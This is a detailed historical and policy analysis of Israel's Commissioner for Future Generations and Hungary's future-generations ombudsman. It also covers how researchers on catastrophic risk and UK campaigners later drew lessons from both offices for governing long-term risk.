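# The Future-Generations Commissioners of Israel and Hungary as Precedents for Governing Long-Term Risk

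## Israel's Commission for Future Generations: its powers, its work and its end

In the 2000s the parliaments of Israel and Hungary each set up a public office to represent people not yet born. These people cannot vote, and elected governments have reasons to neglect them. A minister who funds a benefit thirty years away is blamed for the cost now and will not be in office to receive the credit. This tendency to favour near-term benefits over larger long-term ones is usually called short-termism. Both parliaments hoped to correct it from inside the state by giving one official the legal task of speaking for future generations. Neither office lasted in its original form, and researchers on catastrophic risk have since studied both for lessons.

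### From bill to law

Israel's commission preceded Hungary's. On 10 January 2000 Joseph (Tommy) Lapid, leader of the liberal party Shinui, and five colleagues tabled a bill in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for a Commissioner for Future Generations. The fullest account of what followed is *Commission for Future Generations in the Knesset*, by Shlomo Shoham, the only person who ever held the post, and Lamay, a colleague from his office. They describe a measure imposed from the top, with no public campaign and no public discussion outside parliament, and think this is probably what made the law possible. In Hungary the first push came from an NGO.

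In his explanatory notes, Lapid gave short-termism as the reason for the bill. He wrote that politicians attend to what worries their voters today and hope the rest will become the problem of another government and another Knesset. Besides environmental harm, his examples included damage to pension funds, "the implications of genetic biology" and the results of technological development. He also wrote that earlier attention to the future would have prevented the millennium bug, a fault in older software that stored years as two digits. None of these examples is a catastrophe in the sense later researchers mean, but risk from new technology was part of the case for the office from the start.

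The bill was scaled back on its way through parliament. Lapid wanted a free-standing public corporation, but the finance minister appealed against that form. Justice Ministry lawyers had helped to redraft the text by the time the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee met on 31 July 2000. According to the Knesset's record, *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (2000), the sitting lasted fifteen minutes, with two members present. The Finance Ministry's representative expected the commission to cost several million shekels a year, and the chair, Amnon Rubinstein, suggested "between 2 and 10 million". Lapid, whose own estimate was about one million, protested that such a figure would frighten off every supporter. Rubinstein settled on one to two million.

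The two men also agreed to list the subjects the Commissioner could deal with. Another member, Yael Dayan, had made her support conditional on a list, and Lapid agreed with her because he thought the office could stray into politics without one. Shoham also attended, as the committee's legal adviser.

The Knesset passed the law on 19 March 2001. Shoham and Lamay set it beside the original bill, and the main differences, with the terms of office added from the two texts, are these:

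| | Lapid's bill, January 2000 | Law, March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Separate statutory corporation | Unit within the Knesset |
| Task | Represent future generations before the Knesset and the government | Give opinions on legislation and advise Knesset members |
| Ministers | Must consult the Commissioner before issuing regulations under laws he has flagged | No such duty |
| Subjects | Open list | Twelve fields, without defence and foreign affairs |
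| Selection | Secret ballot of the whole Knesset | Speaker appoints, from names that a public committee recommends |
| Term | Seven years, once only | Five years, renewable |
| "Future generations" | Anyone not yet born who will belong to the population | No definition |

The most serious loss was the ministers' duty to consult. Many decisions that bind future generations start in ministries, long before a bill reaches parliament, and Shoham and Lamay regretted that the law gave them no direct authority to advise the government. They also thought that no coalition would have agreed to more than an advisory body inside the Knesset, funded from the Knesset's budget. The change in the method of selection gave the Speaker control of the appointment, which proved very important in 2006.

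### What the Commissioner could do

Section 34 of the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), an amendment to the law that governs parliament's own workings, set out the Commissioner's part in lawmaking. The Knesset secretariat had to send him every bill tabled, and the committees had to send him the regulations they received for approval or consultation. He then identified the items of "special interest" to future generations. For bills, he notified the Speaker, who informed the chairs of the committees responsible, and the chairs had to invite him to the discussion. If he gave an opinion, a summary of it went to the full Knesset with the bill, in the explanatory notes if he gave it before the first reading and in an annex if he gave it later. He could also join any other committee discussion, although a legally confidential one required the chair's consent.

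Under this procedure, members did not have to follow the Commissioner's advice. The statute lets him give opinions, submit reports with recommendations and advise members, but it does not let him veto or initiate laws. The claim that he could do both still circulates, and one likely origin is the Commission's own publicity. An English brochure, the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations*, credits the office with "the means to prevent such legislation from taking place" and with "authority to initiate bills".

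The Commissioner had to find Knesset members willing to introduce any new law he wanted. Two members did so for the Commission's bill to make sustainable development a constitutional right. The governing coalition insisted on making it an ordinary law, and when Shoham and Lamay wrote, they were still negotiating the text with the government. Discussing vetoes, they write that an unelected Commissioner "cannot stop legislation created through a democratic process".

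The veto claim has a basis in section 34(e) of the law, which required committee chairs, when setting the date of a discussion with the Commissioner, to allow him "reasonable time" to gather data and prepare an opinion. The unofficial English translation leaves what is reasonable to "his discretion", where "his" could refer to either the chair or the Commissioner. Some later accounts have taken it to mean the Commissioner, but the Hebrew text specifies the discretion of the committee chair. A chair could have ruled that two days were enough, and the Commissioner had no right of appeal under the statute.

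The commissioner had stronger powers to obtain information. Under section 35 he could demand any document he needed for his work from ministries, local authorities, state companies and other bodies subject to the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor. A minister could refuse only if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, and still had to release any harmless part. Other laws that forbade disclosure still applied.

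Shoham used this power often. He obtained monitoring results on water pollution and the internal minutes of the committee that approves human experiments involving genetic intervention. He also sought the records of a state-owned electrochemical plant that had closed in 2004, leaving contaminated ground and, by the Commission's account, a majority of employees with related illnesses. The government was not dealing with the matter, so he gave what he had to the press, and legal attention followed. Members of parliament had no comparable right to documents at the time, so this was arguably the most valuable power the law gave him.

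### The delay power in practice

Shoham and Lamay call the right to reasonable time "an implied authority to create a delay in the legislative process". A delay of a week or two hardly matters for an ordinary bill, but it matters a great deal for bills tied to the state budget, because the Knesset had to pass the year's budget by March or dissolve itself and face elections. Being able to hold up part of the budget package gave the commissioner leverage, but using it risked turning both the coalition and the opposition against him, since neither wanted an early election. According to Shoham and Lamay, he therefore used the power very rarely, and only behind the scenes.

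One documented case concerned a law on integrating children with special needs into ordinary schools. The law was ready for enactment, but the government wanted to postpone it for a few years to stay within the planned budget. Shoham challenged the Finance Ministry in committee. He argued that postponement would save less than 1 per cent of the budget, while thousands of children would lose their chance of an ordinary education and society would pay far more for them as adults. He also let officials know, a few days before the vote on the 2003 budget, that he would ask the chair for time to write a fuller opinion if necessary. The government gave in, and the law went ahead.

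This account of the office's strongest example is its own, and no outside account confirms that the threat moved the government. The open argument in committee may have had as much effect. Even if the account is accurate, the Commissioner's bargaining position depended on a deadline close enough to worry the Treasury and a chair who might plausibly grant him the time, neither of which he controlled. Shoham seems not to have considered the clause essential. When members complained about it in 2010, he told them he would not mind if they repealed it.

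### Five years of work

Shoham, a retired judge, took office in late 2001. The Knesset was raising its own budget while cutting welfare, and the press treated the Commission as a luxury. Members quickly introduced two bills, one to reduce the Commission's authority and one to abolish it, but neither succeeded. The Commission responded by seeking media coverage, expecting politicians to take notice of a body the public had heard of. Shoham and Lamay report that this worked, and that the phrase "future generations" began to appear in parliamentary debates and Supreme Court decisions.

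The law did not define "future generations", so the commission had to decide whom it represented. It chose a very near horizon, "the next baby to be born tomorrow morning", and also included children already alive. One of the first bills it supported, which became law, required all proposed legislation to state its effect on children. The commission adopted sustainable development as its general principle, which means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It also recognized that this concept does not cover some technologies that could change the world, and gave human reproductive cloning as an example.

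The commission's small staff could not examine every decision, so Shoham preferred to influence the bodies that make decisions. For the 2004 law on the coastal environment, he pressed for a balanced membership of the committee that would rule on building by the shore. He expected most ministries to want looser restrictions, so he argued for including planners, marine biologists and environmental groups alongside them. He also sat on the steering committee for a new pension law and said he had helped keep Israel Railways' assets for the railway's own development. All of these matters would have effects over decades. The commission's listed fields excluded defence and foreign affairs, and therefore war. Shoham and Lamay welcomed this omission because it kept the office politically neutral.

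In November 2010, Shoham gave the House Committee, which runs the Knesset's internal affairs, a count of the Commission's work, recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010). Over five years, the Commission had intervened in 273 matters, 93 of them bills, and had submitted 145 position papers and opinions and 73 recommendations for legislation. Some accounts instead give 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. This is probably a misreading that adds the 93 bills to the 73 recommendations. Shoham presented the 93 as bills in which the office intervened and did not say how they ended. The figures are the office's own, and they measure its activity rather than how many laws changed as a result.

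The budget never allowed more than about four professional staff. Shoham put the office's cost at 2.3 million shekels a year for six posts, including his own, while the man who wanted to close it put the cost at 5 million.

### The vacancy and the repeal

The Commission had no expiry date, although some accounts of its end give the impression that it was a five-year experiment that ran out. Five years was the Commissioner's term, which the Speaker could renew. Section 40 required the Speaker to appoint a successor, if at all possible, between ninety and thirty days before the term ended, and section 48 provided for a member of the Commission's staff to exercise all the Commissioner's powers while the post was empty.

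Shoham's term ran out in November 2006. By then Israel had a new government, and the new Speaker, Dalia Itzik, had not convened the committee that was supposed to recommend candidates. On 30 October the House Committee instead took up a bill to abolish the post. Its sponsor, the coalition chairman Avigdor Itzhaki, wanted to exempt it from the usual 45-day wait. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006) records his reason, which was that a new Commissioner would have a legal right to a full term. The statute allowed the Speaker to remove a sitting Commissioner only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a criminal conviction, but it did little to protect the post itself, which was therefore easier to abolish between Commissioners.

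Itzik backed him, telling the committee that the cost was intolerable and that Parliament's legal advisers and its Research and Information Center could do the job. She said she had never received a paper from the Commission in her fourteen years as a member, though it had existed for only five of them. She added that Avraham Poraz, one of Lapid's co-sponsors, had told her the experiment was a failure. Itzhaki found the office inefficient and promised a better law soon afterwards, but his bill contained no provision for one.

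Opponents attacked the procedure as much as the substance. Shelly Yachimovich said that the deadline for appointing a successor had already passed and that the Knesset was breaking its own law; the committee's chair disputed her dates. Yachimovich agreed that the office needed review, but said its problem was a complete lack of authority. Zehava Galon said that some people in the coalition had disliked the office's interventions on the budget. Reuven Rivlin, Itzik's predecessor as Speaker and no admirer of the law, reminded colleagues that the Commissioner's job was to stand up to members rather than assist them. He proposed a temporary appointment while they considered the matter. The committee granted the exemption by 15 votes to 4.

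That bill did not become law, but the vacancy that one Speaker had created was still unfilled four years later. Moshe Gafni, who brought a new repeal bill with Yariv Levin in 2010, argued that the Knesset should repeal the law establishing the post because it was breaking that law by leaving the post empty.

Cost played a smaller part in the House Committee's debate of 23 November 2010 than it had in 2006. Gafni complained that legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the High Court already constrained members, and that the Commissioner was one constraint too many. He also disliked the title, which in Hebrew recalls the British High Commissioner. Rachel Adatto, speaking for the opposition party Kadima, thought the office was no longer needed because parliament now had many environmentally minded members and a strong ministry to deal with.

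Levin, who chaired the meeting, made the most careful case. He accepted that members should have data on long-term consequences but objected to an unelected official recommending decisions. He said he could argue with another member as an equal but not with "the Oracle of Delphi", and that anyone who holds an opinion brings a personal agenda to it. Dov Khenin also distinguished data from judgment but reached the opposite conclusion. He said the research centre supplied information, but short-term pressures were so strong that parliament also needed someone to argue for the long-term view, which members would remain free to reject.

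Environmental groups and the student union proposed a scaled-down version of the office, and Shoham was willing to give up the title. Levin thought the groups' draft, which added a public council, was much worse than the existing law. The committee approved the repeal bill for its first reading by 4 votes to 1. The bill's operative text was one line voiding the chapter the Knesset had added in 2001.

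Most accounts date the abolition to 2010. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), quoting the researcher Teschner, attributes it to the Commission's cost and to Knesset members' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". The debates support both explanations, although what Levin described as authority was mostly the public weight of an official opinion.

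Knesset members have tried at least once to re-establish the Commission. In 2021 five members, including Alon Tal and Ze'ev Binyamin Begin, introduced a bill to do so, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021). It took much of its wording from Lapid's first draft, such as the definition of future generations as people not yet born and the open list of subjects.

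## Hungary's independent commissioner and the deputy post that replaced it

Hungary's law, unlike Israel's, grew out of a public campaign. Védegylet (Protect the Future), a green NGO, drafted a bill and then spent seven years trying to get parliament to pass it.

### Seven years of campaigning

Benedek Jávor, one of the campaigners, describes the early history in his chapter of the *Handbook of intergenerational justice* (2006). Védegylet presented its bill in spring 2000, although the office's own later history gives 2001. László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, wrote the bill. In 1994, under his presidency, the Court had ruled that the state may not let the environment deteriorate or allow the risk of it. Under this non-derogation principle, once the law provides a certain level of environmental protection, the state may lower it only if another fundamental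 right or constitutional value makes that unavoidable.

Jávor had looked at bodies for future generations in other countries and found most of them purely consultative, "'heads' that think and speak but without real 'punch'". His group therefore chose an ombudsman, a kind of official Hungary already had. Ombudsmen, whom parliament usually elects, investigate complaints against public bodies, and Hungary had a general one and separate ones for data protection and minorities. The model also avoided an awkward question about legitimacy. People not yet born could not help choose the ombudsman, but nobody expects the people an ombudsman protects to do so.

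Under the bill, the new ombudsman would represent future generations in any long-term decision that fundamentally affected their conditions of life. Jávor's examples included pension systems, state debt, infrastructure and cultural heritage. The ombudsman would also investigate private companies, because they make many of the decisions that do lasting damage.

Some opponents feared that a commissioner for the environment would lead to one for every right in the constitution. Jávor replied that the commissioner's subject would be justice between generations, not the environment, though most of the cases would arise there. He also argued in advance against a cheaper solution, a deputy within the general ombudsman's office. The general ombudsman protects living citizens, who often gain at the expense of later ones, and Jávor thought one institution could not represent both.

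Politicians took little interest at first. More than a hundred activists, scholars and journalists attended Védegylet's conference on the bill at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in August 2000, but fewer than half a dozen members of parliament and officials came. That November the group set up a "shadow" ombudsman, a network of NGOs that took on the kinds of cases an official ombudsman would have handled.

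Two Socialist members, Katalin Szili and Gyula Hegyi, then introduced the bill without their party's support. The environment committee approved it, but two other committees narrowly voted it down. After the Socialists came to power in spring 2002, Szili and Hegyi tried again in June. Two committees approved the bill, and the rest never discussed it. Védegylet also failed to win over the environment ministry and the general ombudsman, who both feared interference in their own work.

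The bill's prospects improved in 2005, when Védegylet campaigned for Sólyom, by then a member of its board, to become president of the republic. Parliament narrowly elected him on 7 June, so the bill's author was now head of state and could nominate ombudsmen. In November 2007 all five parliamentary parties agreed on a text, and parliament passed it almost unanimously as an amendment to the existing ombudsman law.

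The text they agreed on was narrower than Sólyom's draft. The Commissioner was to check how well the country enforced its laws protecting nature and the environment. Pensions, public debt and most risks from new technology now fell outside his remit unless they affected the environment. The change also weakened Jávor's answer to the opponents, because the post was now legally an environmental one. Hungarians soon called its holder the green ombudsman.

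A nominee for the post needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, and the first rounds of the election failed. On 26 May 2008 members elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer whom Sólyom had nominated, to a six-year term.

### What the Hungarian Commissioner could do

Fülöp acknowledged in the preface to the *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) that his findings were not binding. He could take a series of steps that put increasing pressure on a public body or a polluter.

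Investigations usually began with a complaint. Anyone could send one, but in most cases the complainant had to exhaust all administrative appeals first, and the matter could not already be before a court. Fülöp could also open an investigation on his own initiative, as he did when the state suspended passenger trains on some minor railway lines. He could demand the information he needed, including confidential material. If he found a breach of the constitutional right to a healthy environment, he issued a recommendation, and the body concerned had 30 days to answer it.

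He could also act to suspend an administrative measure while its legality was under review. This power mattered because environmental damage often cannot be undone once a permit has been used. During a reorganisation of regional waterworks, Fülöp asked the National Council of Property Management, which managed state property, to delay carrying out its decision until he had finished investigating. This led to a dispute over whether the matter fell within his remit. He argued that it did, because how a state runs its water supply directly affects the right to a healthy environment.

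A lawsuit normally ended an ombudsman's involvement, but the 2007 law made an exception for environmental cases, so Fülöp could join a case or start one himself. According to the Parliamentary Commissioner's summary, the office joined three administrative cases and one civil case in its first period and started one of its own. The civil case concerned a metal works in Borsod whose brown smoke drifted over a village. The court of first instance banned the plant from operating, though its judgment was not yet final when the office reported it. Fülöp could also turn to the Constitutional Court. He did so when the government relaxed the noise rules for festivals, arguing that this lowered protection without good reason.

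Finally, he could comment on draft laws and speak in parliament. Ministries usually sent him the most important environmental drafts, but he sometimes learned of them only informally. The Israeli Commissioner had better formal access to legislation, since the Knesset secretariat had to send him every bill.

Fülöp was otherwise much better protected and equipped than Shoham. Parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds vote, the same majority it had needed to elect him. He had 35 staff, including lawyers and environmental experts, while Shoham had only six posts. His budget was about 160 million forints, or roughly 600,000 euros at the time.

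### The caseload and the radar on Tubes hill

The office was fully running by December 2008. By the end of 2009 it had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97 of them. It issued formal statements in 37 cases and found improprieties in 26. It also took part in 81 consultations on draft laws and proposed 17 new laws or amendments. The office reported these figures itself, and like Shoham's, they mostly measure activity.

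One of the investigations concerned a military radar station planned for Tubes, a hill above the city of Pécs. The site lay in the protective zone of the limestone aquifer that supplies drinking water to the city's 160,000 people. Fülöp's office found that the plan broke the requirements for such zones in many respects. The Budapest Metropolitan Court still let the project stand, holding that special rules for military construction overrode the rules protecting water sources. Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the court agreed with him and annulled the construction licence. The army could have applied again, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not be built on Tubes.

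This success came from a power that Shoham never had. He could not have acted on the case, because the Knesset had left defence out of his fields. But Fülöp did not win it alone, since residents had been protesting and litigating for several years. The office's account does not separate his effect from theirs.

Most of the caseload was more ordinary. Spatial planning and noise drew the most complaints, and the office also dealt with livestock smells, rules for flying model aircraft and a noisy village playground. The people who complained wanted relief for themselves. Fülöp's office argued that protecting today's environment largely serves future generations too, which is a fair argument for protecting an aquifer but much less convincing for quietening a playground. An ombudsman who depends on complaints hears mainly from living people, so its work tends to focus on present concerns. Fülöp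 tried to correct for this with six-year research projects on climate and energy policy, environmental information and sustainable local communities.

Fülöp's record on legislation was mixed. His office helped draft a bill on world heritage sites from the beginning, and the final text included much of what it proposed. He also objected to an amendment on thermal water. Operators who pumped hot water out of the ground for energy had to return it afterwards, and the amendment let the authorities exempt them. Parliament's environment committee supported him unanimously and President Sólyom vetoed the law, but parliament passed it anyway.

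### The merger of 2012

In April 2010 Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, and its Christian Democratic ally KDNP won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without the opposition. They adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 and an Ombudsman Act later that year, and both took effect on 1 January 2012.

The reform merged three ombudsman offices, those for civil rights, minorities and future generations, into a single office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights (the chief commissioner). It abolished a fourth, for data protection, and gave its work to a new authority, so the common description of the reform as a merger of four ombudsmen into one is not quite accurate. The data protection office ended on the last day of 2011, as its last holder, András Jóri, recalls in *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* (2026). The European Union's Court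 of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting his term short, because EU law requires independent data protection authorities. EU law had no such requirement for an ombudsman for future generations.

Under the new system, two deputies assist the chief commissioner, one for minorities and one for future generations. Jávor had warned against this arrangement. Fülöp, whose term had more than two years left, stayed on as deputy until he resigned in 2012.

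### What the deputy can and cannot do

The constitution now names the post, which it did not do in Fülöp's time, and describes its task as protecting the interests of future generations. This mandate is wider than the environmental one of 2007, but the deputy has far less power to pursue it.

The deputy kept the powers of a public advocate. Under the Ombudsman Act, he monitors how the state treats the interests of future generations, warns public bodies and the public of dangers to those interests, proposes legislation and follows the national sustainable development strategy. He may do all this in his own name. He takes part in the chief commissioner's investigations but cannot open one himself, and he can only propose that the chief go to the Constitutional Court. If the chief declines, the chief must give parliament the reasons in the annual report.

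The loss of direct access to the Constitutional Court was more serious because the Fundamental Law also restricted who could apply there. Until the end of 2011 anyone in Hungary could ask the Court to review a law, so Fülöp needed nobody's consent. Since then only a short list of office-holders and bodies, which includes the chief commissioner but not his deputies, has been able to request a general review.

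The chief commissioner also nominates the deputies, which the president used to do. Parliament still elects them by a two-thirds majority for six-year terms.

Before her term ended in 2025, the other deputy commissioner, Erzsébet Szalayné Sándor, who was responsible for minorities, published statements on segregation in church schools and on a law that let municipalities restrict who could move in. The commissioner's office removed them from its website in November 2025, according to Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026). The chief commissioner, Imre Juhász, said she had issued them without meeting internal requirements. In June 2026 he published his own report, which reached essentially the same conclusion about the law. By then more than two hundred restrictive local ordinances had come into force. The future-generations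 deputy was not involved, but the office could remove his public statements in the same way, and they are the main instrument he has left.

### Szabó and Bándi

Marcel Szabó, an international lawyer, succeeded Fülöp in 2012. According to his CV on the website of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, he had earlier worked for the foreign ministry and for the government's commissioner for the Danube. He put much of his effort into international work, which the Act includes among the deputy's duties. In 2014 he hosted a conference in Budapest that led to a network of similar institutions in other countries. He left in 2016 to become a judge of the Constitutional Court.

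Parliament elected Gyula Bándi, a professor of environmental law, in February 2017 by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. At his hearing, he named air pollution, soil protection, energy efficiency and animal protection as priorities.

The best-known court case of Bándi's time in office concerned groundwater. In July 2018 parliament passed an amendment that would have let people drill wells down to 80 metres without a permit or notification. Bándi had argued against loosening the rules. President János Áder sent the law to the Constitutional Court before signing it, and the Court struck it down in Decision 13/2018. The judges held that the state must preserve water resources for future generations, and that the amendment lowered existing protection without sufficient reason.

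This was a better result than Fülöp had obtained over thermal water, where the president used a political veto and parliament overrode it. The deputy could not have achieved it alone, because he supplied the argument but needed a president with standing to use it before the Court. The judges relied on a doctrine that dated from Sólyom's Court in 1994, well before Hungary had a commissioner for future generations.

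Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, views the post favourably and credits the Hungarian model with an outstanding role at home and internationally. This praise is easier to defend for the deputies' influence on legal thinking than for their power to stop a project. Since 2012 no deputy has been able to take a case to the highest court on their own authority, as Fülöp did over Tubes.

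### The post in December 2026

Bándi is in his second term. The speaker's proposal to re-elect him, the Országgyűlés' *Az alapvető jogok biztosának a jövő nemzedékek érdekeinek védelmét ellátó helyettese megválasztásáról* (2022), set the start at 22 February 2023, so the term should last until February 2029. *The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and His Two Deputies Attended the Meeting* (2025), published by the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, records that he appeared before parliament's justice committee as deputy in May 2025. No report of his departure has emerged since.

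The politics around him changed when Tisza, Péter Magyar's party, defeated Fidesz on 12 April 2026 and won a majority large enough to amend the constitution (Rajczyk, *Odbudowa debaty publicznej na Węgrzech*, 2026). Magyar's government took office in May and soon used that majority against officials from the Orbán years. A constitutional amendment ended the terms of President Tamás Sulyok and five constitutional judges, according to Népszava's *Kettős nyomás* (2026). In August parliament approved András Baka, a former judge and critic of Orbán, as the new president (Euronews, *Hungary parliament approves Orbán-critic former judge as president*, 2026).

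Baka's election could eventually affect the deputy post, because the president nominates the chief commissioner, who nominates the deputies. Juhász, whom Sulyok had nominated, was still chief commissioner in June 2026.

By early December there were no reports that the government had changed the deputy's powers or proposed restoring an independent commissioner. Its main institutional plan for the environment is a national authority. *Új környezetvédelmi csúcsszerv jön létre januártól* (Székely, 2026) reports that this authority will split off from the environment ministry but remain under the direction of the minister, László Gajdos. It is due to start work on 1 January 2027. *Kormányszóvivő* (Ancsy, 2026) lists its tasks, which include licensing and inspecting battery factories, penalizing them, and running a "green guard" of at least 50 people to act against illegal dumping, damage to forests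 and cruelty to animals. The authority will be able to issue binding decisions, which Fülöp never could, but it will answer to a minister. Védegylet had ruled out such an arrangement in 2000 because a commissioner for future generations would have to investigate the ministries themselves.

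## How researchers on catastrophic risk have used the two cases

By 2016 Israel had repealed its law and Hungary had reduced its commissioner to a deputy. That year Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan presented a paper at a conference held by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. The paper was about what Britain could learn from such offices. The journal *Futures* published it as *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018). SJ Beard and Tom Hobson later reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), with notes on what had happened since.

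### The argument for starting with a weak body

Jones and colleagues define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. The most extreme of these are existential risks, where the event would end civilisation or humanity. Nuclear war and pandemics could happen in any year and are fairly well understood. Jones and colleagues think that emerging risks from new technology, including synthetic biology, geoengineering and AI, need more attention.

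Any one government has little incentive to reduce such a risk, because the country that acts bears the burden while the whole world benefits. Much of the benefit goes to people not yet born, so short-termism makes the neglect worse, and markets do not correct it. Jones and colleagues assume that the interests of future people matter and do not try to prove it. They acknowledge the well-known philosophical difficulty that present choices affect which people will exist at all, but note that several theories of justice between generations could support the assumption.

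For evidence, they compared six bodies, in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales. They judged each by its effect on decisions, by whether it got politicians and the public to discuss future generations, and by how long it lasted. They admit that the first test is vague. The bodies had such different powers that a narrow definition of impact would have unfairly excluded some.

The bodies in Finland, Scotland and Singapore could do research, give advice and educate, and all three were still running when the paper came out. Hungary's Commissioner could go to court. Jones and colleagues wrote that Israel's could initiate and veto bills, though in fact he could do neither. Both offices no longer existed by the time of the paper. The Welsh commissioner had started work only in 2016, too recently to show whether the office would last. Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians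 tend to reject institutions that receive "too much power, too early in their lifespan".

Their explanation is that a body's powers should be in proportion to how legitimate the public and politicians think it is. A new office has little legitimacy and has to earn more by working openly and winning support in all parties. The argument allows for a stronger body later, which makes it more attractive than a simple preference for weak institutions.

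The British constitution strengthens their case. A country with a written constitution can entrench an office so that an ordinary majority cannot remove it. The UK Parliament can repeal any statute and cannot bind its successors, so a British commissioner would depend almost entirely on political support, which a new one would have had little time to build.

Some of the Hungarian evidence is weaker than Jones and colleagues suggest. They write that Fülöp's investigations often led to legal cases, "over 200 substantive cases a year". That figure probably refers to complaints and investigations, because his office counted hundreds of those in its first period but only five court cases. The difference matters because Jones and colleagues think his interventions against private and government interests probably created the pressure to cut his powers.

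### The dilemma and the recommendations

Jones and colleagues think that protecting future generations would require a transformation of politics, and that an institution strong enough to achieve it is "deeply incompatible with current politics". So it seems reformers cannot propose anything both effective and realistic. Jones and colleagues chose a realistic proposal because they think a small step is better than none and may prepare the way for larger ones. They conclude that it is "perhaps" politically impossible to avoid irrevocable damage to future generations.

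They made seven recommendations:

- Form an All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on Future Generations. Such groups are informal, and ten interested parliamentarians are enough to start one.
- Require the explanatory note to every government bill to describe the bill's long-term risks.
- Bring research institutes and think tanks together in an expert panel to advise the government.
- Include the rights of future generations in a British Bill of Rights, if Parliament ever passes one.
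- In the longer term, create a joint committee of both Houses to check every government bill against the interests of future generations, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights does for human rights.
- Give any institution for future generations an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology.
- Mobilise civil society to build support across the parties.

Jones and colleagues also considered, but did not recommend, the philosopher Rupert Read's proposal for a third house of Parliament, whose "Guardians", chosen by lot, could veto laws that threatened the basic needs of future people. They had doubts about selection by lot, but their main objection was that institutions with veto powers had not lasted. They credit only one of their six cases, Israel's, with a veto, so this objection rests on a single office that did not really have that power.

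### What came of the recommendations in Britain

The parliamentary group existed before the paper appeared in print. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge students created the group in October 2017, after a research project on how other countries represent future generations. The MP Daniel Zeichner chaired it, and seventeen other MPs and peers joined, including the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. The Centre agreed to provide the secretariat and expected the group to lead to more productive discussion of existential risk.

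*APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), written by a former member of the group's secretariat, reports that membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. The group's initial funding was about £30,000. The author credits it with helping to bring about a House of Lords committee on risk management and a government promise to review how it assesses risk. The group also campaigned for a future generations commissioner in Scotland, and the Scottish government was planning one in 2021.

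In late 2025, weeatquince reviewed these results and lowered the rating for the work on risk from high to medium, and for the Scottish work from medium to low. The UK's risk assessment had become more detailed and covered some risks over five years instead of two. But the public risk register still left out AI risk and very unlikely disasters such as supervolcanoes, although the government was funding research on AI safety. Scotland still had no commissioner. These are an insider's ratings, but they are more credible because weeatquince was willing to lower them.

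The group had meanwhile lapsed for a time, for reasons unrelated to its power. By early 2024 one person was running the secretariat. She had to leave for a family emergency, and without steady funding to hire cover, the group lost its registration in March. It registered again in November 2025 and resumed its events. Politicians have little reason to abolish a group with no powers, but such a group may also lack the guaranteed staff and money it needs to keep going.

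The group also backed a much more ambitious bill from Lord Bird, an independent peer who wanted public bodies to publish assessments of how their plans would affect future generations. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) also provides for national wellbeing goals, a joint parliamentary committee and a Commission for Future Generations for the whole country. The assessments and the committee resemble what Jones and colleagues had recommended, but the commission goes well beyond the informal group they had advised starting with.

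In the Lords debate of 4 February 2022, Bird said his bill had begun as an imitation of the Welsh Act, and he thanked the parliamentary group (Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022)). He did not take Israel or Hungary as his model. The Lords passed the bill that day, but it did not get through the Commons before the session ended (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22*). Bird introduced it again in the next session, but it was still in the Lords in October 2023 (UK Parliament's entry for the second version, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022)), and it lapsed too.

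More recent campaigning has focused on a parliamentary committee. Shortly before Britain's 2024 general election, a committee of senior MPs recommended creating a Committee for the Future, as an adviser to the MPs recounts in *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, published by the School of International Futures. The United Nations University counts at least 14 such committees or similar bodies in Latin America, Europe and Asia, so Britain would be adopting an established model.

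Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Zuzarte Tully (2026) renewed the case for the committee in March 2026 in *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy*, and campaigners met MPs that month. The UK Youth Climate Coalition, one of the groups at the meeting, published its account in *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026), when the committee was still only a proposal. The proposal is close to the joint committee that Jones and colleagues wanted, but its supporters argue for it on different grounds. Davies-Tyrie and colleagues open with the cost of living, housing and the health service. The young people whom the UK Youth Climate Coalition surveyed raised climate and biodiversity most often, along with public services and housing. Catastrophe from new technology, the reason Jones and colleagues gave for acting, is not prominent in either publication.

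### John and MacAskill's longtermist reforms

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill set out a larger programme. They start from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They argue that future people will in all probability outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, and matter just as much. They trace short-termism in government to poor information about the future, politicians' motives and institutions such as elections, and so propose several remedies.

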